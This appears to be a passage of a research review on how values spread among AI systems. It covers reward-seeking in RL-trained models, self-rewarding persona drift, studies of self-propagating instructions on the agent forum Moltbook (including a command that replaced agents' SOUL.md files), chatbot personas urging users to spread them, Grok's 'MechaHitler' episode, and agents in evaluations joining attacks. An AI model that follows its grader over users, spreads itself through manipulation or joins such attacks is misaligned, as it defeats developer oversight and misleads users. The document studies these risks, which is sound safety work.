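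*Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a toy model, proposed a similar hypothesis. In that model, enough variety could make reward-seeking dominant, no matter how rare it was at the start.

The evidence from trained models is mixed. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find this effect. The two models had different training, so the results don't necessarily conflict. To test the prediction directly, researchers could train copies of one model with the same computing power but different numbers of environments.

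Reward-seeking could become common in this way without being self-propagating, because developers spread the trait each time they reinforce it.

### When the judge is a model

In all of these loops, whoever or whatever chooses the training data determines how the model changes. The model being trained produces a range of answers, and the same set could make it bolder or more cautious depending on which ones the judge selects. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) makes the related point that rewards reflect the judgements built into the selection process, which may not be those of the people who set it up. For example, an automated scorer that checks only whether an agent finished its task will reward finishing even when a person would have wanted the agent to stop.

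Several common training methods use a model as the judge. The model may rate another model's answers, check answers against a written list of principles, or rate its own work. The judge's values can then spread through its choices. If it even slightly prefers risky answers, the model it trains will become more risk-loving, and developers may later use that model as a judge.

When a model rates itself, small differences can grow. Suppose its agreement with risk is 2p − 1, where p is the share of its own answers that are risky. A model that starts at 60% has an agreement of 0.2 and a spread of 0.49, so it moves to 70% and then to 88%. A model that starts at 40% moves to 30% and then to 12%. As in conformity, the majority tendency gains, but here the model conforms to its own earlier answers.

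In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small Qwen model on rewards it gave itself. The model scored each of its answers from 0 to 9 with no scoring criteria, and most of the prompts were questions about itself or moral dilemmas. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they produced very different personas. One became a Party loyalist, another produced hyphenated word salad, and one learned to announce that its draft deserved full marks. The untrained model had always denied having feelings, but many trained versions claimed to have them, and some described them as human-like. Part of that change came from versions that said yes to almost any question.

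Zhong calls this a toy project, and a model with two billion weights may be easier to influence than a larger one. The runs used two different requests for a score, with 30 runs of each, so the request can't explain most of the variety. Chance in the early answers probably caused much of it.

A judge with stable preferences would make the outcome more predictable but not necessarily better. If a model consistently gave higher marks to answers that shared its values, those values would be self-propagating in the full sense, even though no agent sent a message or left a note. Developers could check for this before a long run by measuring how much the judge agrees with each value they care about and repeating the first round with a judge from a different model family.

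## What has been observed among deployed agents

In nearly all experiments so far, researchers planted a value and watched what happened to it. Records of agents in ordinary use can show whether values arise and spread when no researcher arranges it, but they seldom show why an agent acted as it did. The largest public record comes from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents.

### Moltbook and the people behind it

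Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that works much like Reddit, opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities, while people are only supposed to watch. An agent's owner installs a file of instructions, and the agent then visits the site at set intervals, a routine called the heartbeat.

Moltbook's size depends on whether one counts sign-ups or active agents. The site reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, *Let There Be Claws*, 2026), but most of those agents stayed silent. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts from the first 40 days, written by only about 121,000 authors. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

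Within days, posts in which agents discussed their consciousness, founded a religion or declared humanity obsolete had made international news. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to work out how much of this came from people. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person can tell an agent to post at any time. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours score 0.18, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, which have the same average, score 1.4.

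Li takes a score below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a score above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1. Li also traced six themes that had attracted attention, and none began with an author who posted regularly. One theme, the agents' habit of talking about "my human", echoed the platform's instructions.

These percentages are rough, because Li had no posts of known origin to check the method against, and irregular timing can have other causes. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook changed its heartbeat from every four hours to every 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of the two weeks Li studied. An agent that posted at every visit, with 10 gaps of four hours and then 80 gaps of half an hour, would score 1.2 and look human-influenced even if nobody had intervened. Zerhoudi and colleagues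 also found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents, but these typically acted every few minutes or faster, which looks more like a script than a person typing prompts.

Li says in one place that human-influenced agents returned first after a 44-hour shutdown, and in another that automatic ones did. Without this contradiction, the shutdown might have helped to check the method, because owners had to log their agents back in afterwards.

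There is more direct evidence that people could steer the site. Li cites the security company Wiz's finding that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, and a report by the news site 404 Media that a security flaw let people post as any agent. Four accounts also posted roughly a third of the comments in Li's initial data, almost all on one day. Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, found almost exactly one owner per agent, but they could examine only agents with a linked account on the social network X. This probably excluded most of the accounts that people had registered in bulk.

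The record is still useful despite human involvement. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people configure these agents, but that the agents then keep responding to whatever they encounter on the site. A person can start an idea that agents then spread among themselves, so the important question is whether the agents keep passing it on after that person stops.

### A search for ideas that spread themselves

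Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for such ideas in Moltbook posts up to 18 March 2026. They narrowed the posts down in three steps:

| Posts remaining | Number |
|---|---|
| All posts in the dataset | 1.4 million |
| After removing a spam campaign for a crypto token | 0.7 million |
| With suspicious wording, such as "repost this" or "modify your soul" | About 35,000 |
| Judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6 to be attempts to spread an idea | About 2,000 |

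About 400 authors wrote these 2,000 posts. The researchers searched for related posts by shared links or unusual names, by shared runs of ten words, and by similar meaning. All three methods found essentially the same clusters. In almost every cluster that at first looked like contagion, one agent or a few agents had written most of the posts, and the rest soon stopped when those agents did.

The most prominent cluster promoted a community called "askmoltys" with an invitation for agents to post there, add the full invitation to all their future posts and save this rule in memory. Seven accounts that posted at the same rate, and were probably controlled by one person, wrote most of the posts. Some other agents complied. But when the seven accounts stopped posting, the community went quiet, and the researchers found no sign that those other agents had passed the behavior on, so it had spread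 at most one step from the seven accounts.

An idea with an R₀ (the average number of copies each post leads to) below one can look well established as long as someone keeps promoting it. Suppose promoters write 100 posts a day and each post, whoever wrote it, leads to 0.2 copies on average. The promoters' posts lead to 20 copies, those lead to 4 more, and further copying brings the total to 25 copies a day. If the promoters stop, the copies almost disappear within a few rounds. The number of posts is therefore a poor measure of how contagious an idea is while promoters are active.

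Crustafarianism, a religion based on crustaceans and moulting, was a partial exception. One agent wrote most of the posts, but others contributed more independently, and their posts did not stop entirely when that agent stopped. Agents could also join by running an installation command that replaced their SOUL.md with the church's text. This would have been an effective way to change an agent's values, but fewer than ten of the posts containing the command came from agents other than the main author.

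People may have helped spread Crustafarianism, since it was also popular with humans online and owners could have told their agents about it. Li found that the founding post came from an account whose posts were irregularly timed, and thinks a person wrote it. Price and colleagues more cautiously say that public records can't show how far people prompted the religion.

Papadopoulos and colleagues call their search a "light study". They looked for explicit instructions, so they could have missed an idea that spread because agents liked it. They also searched only posts, not agents' memory files, where an agent could hold a value without posting about it. The result is consistent with their failure to get an idea to spread past one agent on a simulated version of the site.

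### Whether the agents changed one another

Agents could still have influenced one another in less obvious ways. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, define socialisation as a change in an agent's behaviour caused by sustained interaction with other agents. They used a language model to place posts in a mathematical space where those with similar meanings are close together, and ran three tests.

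From the earlier half of their posts to the later half, agents were as likely to move away from the average Moltbook post as towards it.

Second, they tested whether agents learned from votes. They took ten posts by an agent, picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and looked at the agent's next ten posts. Their measure was

net progress = increase in distance from the unpopular posts − increase in distance from the popular posts

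Net progress measures how far an agent's posts move away from unpopular posts and toward popular ones. If an agent's next ten posts are 0.02 further from the unpopular posts and 0.05 closer to the popular ones, net progress is 0.02 − (−0.05) = 0.07. Among real agents, net progress averaged about zero, and randomly shuffling the scores gave almost the same results.

Third, they compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. Agents' posts did not shift towards the posts they had commented on any more than towards random posts from the same day.

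*MoltNet* (2026) came to the opposite conclusion, that agents respond to upvotes and converge on the norms of their communities. Both findings could be right if votes affect how often agents post, or what format they use, more than what they write about. The tests by Li and colleagues are better at detecting a change of subject than a change of values. An agent could start to favour deception while still writing about software. An average near zero could also hide large changes in a few agents.

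Studies of norms face a similar problem. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied how agents respond to posts that urge them to act. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that about 18% of the 39,026 posts in that study urged action and that toxic replies were rare. *Got a Secret?* (2026) describes norm enforcement on Moltbook as inconsistent, with agents only sometimes objecting to risky instructions. Even consistent warnings wouldn't show that a norm had spread, because a model trained to distrust unknown software would give the same warnings from its first day on the site. Researchers would need to show that agents became more likely to warn others after seeing such warnings.

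*Got a Secret?* also suggests how agents could influence each other without lasting change. In its simulation, agents that saw others reveal personal details added further details that nobody had asked for. The examples in their context were enough to cause this, without the agents adopting a norm of sharing. Similarly, some groups in the conformity experiments held an opinion only while their members kept showing it to each other.

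The evidence for success bias is mixed. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) concludes that agents prefer to follow others with high karma, the site's reputation score. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.001 between karma and followers. A few accounts with enormous karma and hardly any posts could distort such a correlation, so the result may depend heavily on which agents a study includes. Both findings are about whom agents follow, which is different from whose values they copy.

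Moltbook's instructions to agents seem to have changed their behaviour much more than other agents did. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity before and after six changes to the files that agents fetch from the site. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do, their average number of actions on the first day fell from 33 to 4. A rule against promoting cryptocurrency in the largest community cut such posts there by 83%. Their share of posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because other posting declined too. General advice, such as upvoting good posts, had no visible effect until it became a step in the agents' checklist.

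These comparisons had no control group, and the site may have enforced some of the limits itself. Still, anyone who could edit a file that agents fetch every 30 minutes could give a large population of them the same new goal, without having to persuade any agent or rely on agents to pass the goal on.

### Persuasive posts and their readers

Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, used a model to label 673,127 posts as political or not and as propaganda or not. They defined propaganda as a deliberate attempt to shape opinion with rhetorical techniques. Political propaganda made up 1% of the posts and came from 1.5% of the agents. Fifty agents wrote 49% of the political propaganda posts.

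Other agents mostly didn't respond to political propaganda with more of it. Of the comments under these posts, 69% were neither political nor propaganda, and 6.6% were political propaganda, about three times the 2.1% found under ordinary posts. The posts may have spread their views a little, but political posts also attract political replies, and agents that already hold a view may seek out posts about it. Jose and colleagues did not check whether the commenters later wrote propaganda elsewhere, which would be better evidence that they had adopted a view.

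*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) examines emotions through links between agents that reply to each other. These links can show that agents' moods are correlated but, again, not that one agent caused another's mood.

Moltbook may also have been a poor place for any value to spread, because its agents had little real contact. In the data that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected, only 40% of posts received a comment, and half of the first comments arrived within a minute. In 91% of the threads with comments, the original author never replied. Of the agents with at least five actions, 93% had stopped before the 40 days ended. In the formula R₀ = dq, these figures suggest a very low d, the number of times a host passes material to others. They are much weaker evidence about q, the chance that an agent takes up a value once it has properly read about it.

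### Chatbot personas that people passed on

People can also carry a value between AI systems. In the LessWrong post *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez described personas that had emerged in long conversations with chatbots, mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o, since about April 2025. The personas tended to talk about spirals, recursion and awakening. Some urged their users to spread them, and users posted prompts online, called "seeds", that were meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that the self-spreading ideas they engineered share themes with these personas.

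The public posts show that users shared these prompts and that the personas had a lot in common, but not that the prompts caused most of the cases. Many people were talking to the same model, so they could have reached the same persona independently. As a hypothetical example, if 100 million people used a chatbot and one in 100,000 reached the persona without help, there would be 1,000 cases. Some of those users would then find each other online and compare their conversations, which would make it look as if the persona had spread from user to user.

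To separate the two explanations, researchers could give the seeds to fresh chatbots and compare their effects with those of equally mystical texts that don't mention spreading. They could also try the seeds on models that rarely produce the persona on their own. If the seeds produced the persona in those models, they would be contributing something the models did not supply.

If a persona does persuade people to spread it, it fits the definition of a self-propagating value, even though each transfer needs a person. People have some advantages over agents as carriers, because they remember the persona after a session ends, can take it to another company's product, and can't be reset by a developer. But they are also slower and can lose interest.

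### Grok and "MechaHitler"

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X, posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Redwood Research cites this as a case where a trait spread through the internet during deployment. Under this interpretation, Grok reads posts on X, so it could read one of its own offensive answers before writing the next. Redwood mentions this interpretation only in passing and doesn't trace how the trait spread.

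xAI gave a different account in posts on X a few days later. It blamed an update to the software around the model, which had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok too easily influenced by users' posts, including extremist ones. The instructions had told Grok not to be afraid of offending people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. On this account, the cause was a single change that affected every conversation at once, together with users who provoked the bot.

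Both explanations could apply, because a bot that mirrors what it reads will also mirror its own earlier posts. Timing could help show how much each contributed. A sudden jump after the update would suggest the new instructions were responsible, while a slow start followed by acceleration, mostly in threads where the name had already appeared, would suggest feedback from Grok's own posts. Only xAI has the logs needed to check this properly.

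A smaller incident a week later is better evidence of transmission. xAI reported that its newer model, Grok 4, had no answer when users asked for its surname, so it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" story. Words from one system had reached another through public web pages. But picking up a name from a search is far from acquiring a lasting tendency to favour what the name stands for, and xAI dealt with the problem by changing the prompt.

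### Agents that share a task

Agents working on the same task can also affect one another. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, for example, later agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left. In a hypothetical case, a large number of agents in an evaluation find a shared message board, and many of them join an attack that others proposed there.

Agents acting together would not be enough to show that a value had spread. Agents in the same evaluation could all have had the same aim, such as a high score, before they read any messages. In that case, they would have learned from the board only how to pursue that aim together.

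Conformity is another possible explanation. An agent that would not have started an attack might join one if it saw that many others had.

Different evidence would support each explanation. If the agents already shared the aim, it should appear in their reasoning before they found the board. If they conformed, they should have become more willing to join as they saw more participants. If a value spread, agents that had used the board and kept some memory of it should behave differently in later, unrelated tasks from copies of the same model that had not used it.

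Agents on Moltbook gained almost nothing by reading one another's posts, and mostly seem not to have engaged with them. Agents working together on a difficult problem have more to gain, because other agents' messages may help them solve it. They are therefore likely to have much closer contact, and values could spread along with the useful information.

### What the early record can rule out

An experimenter decides how many agents meet, how long they talk and which idea they encounter, and so can measure q but has to assume d. Only records of real use can show how often agents read each other, how often new values appear without anyone planting them, and how soon owners or developers remove them. These records also include the people involved, who mattered in almost every case here.

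A search that finds no spread sets only a fairly loose upper limit on how common spread was. Suppose each attempt to start a chain succeeds with probability p. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n failures, we can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. If we count each of the 400 authors in the search by Papadopoulos and colleagues as one attempt, and none started a lasting chain, p is below about 0.75%. That would still allow up to 75 successful chains in 10,000 attempts. The true limit is higher because one person often had several accounts, so the attempts weren't all independent.

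The limit also applies only to the conditions of early 2026. Companies have since released more capable models, which may be more persuasive but may also be harder to persuade. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, stronger models generally resisted better. Agents with longer memories would have more time to pass on a value they had picked up. Agents that shared more work would have more reason to listen to one another, but most of that work takes place inside companies, where outside researchers can't see the messages.
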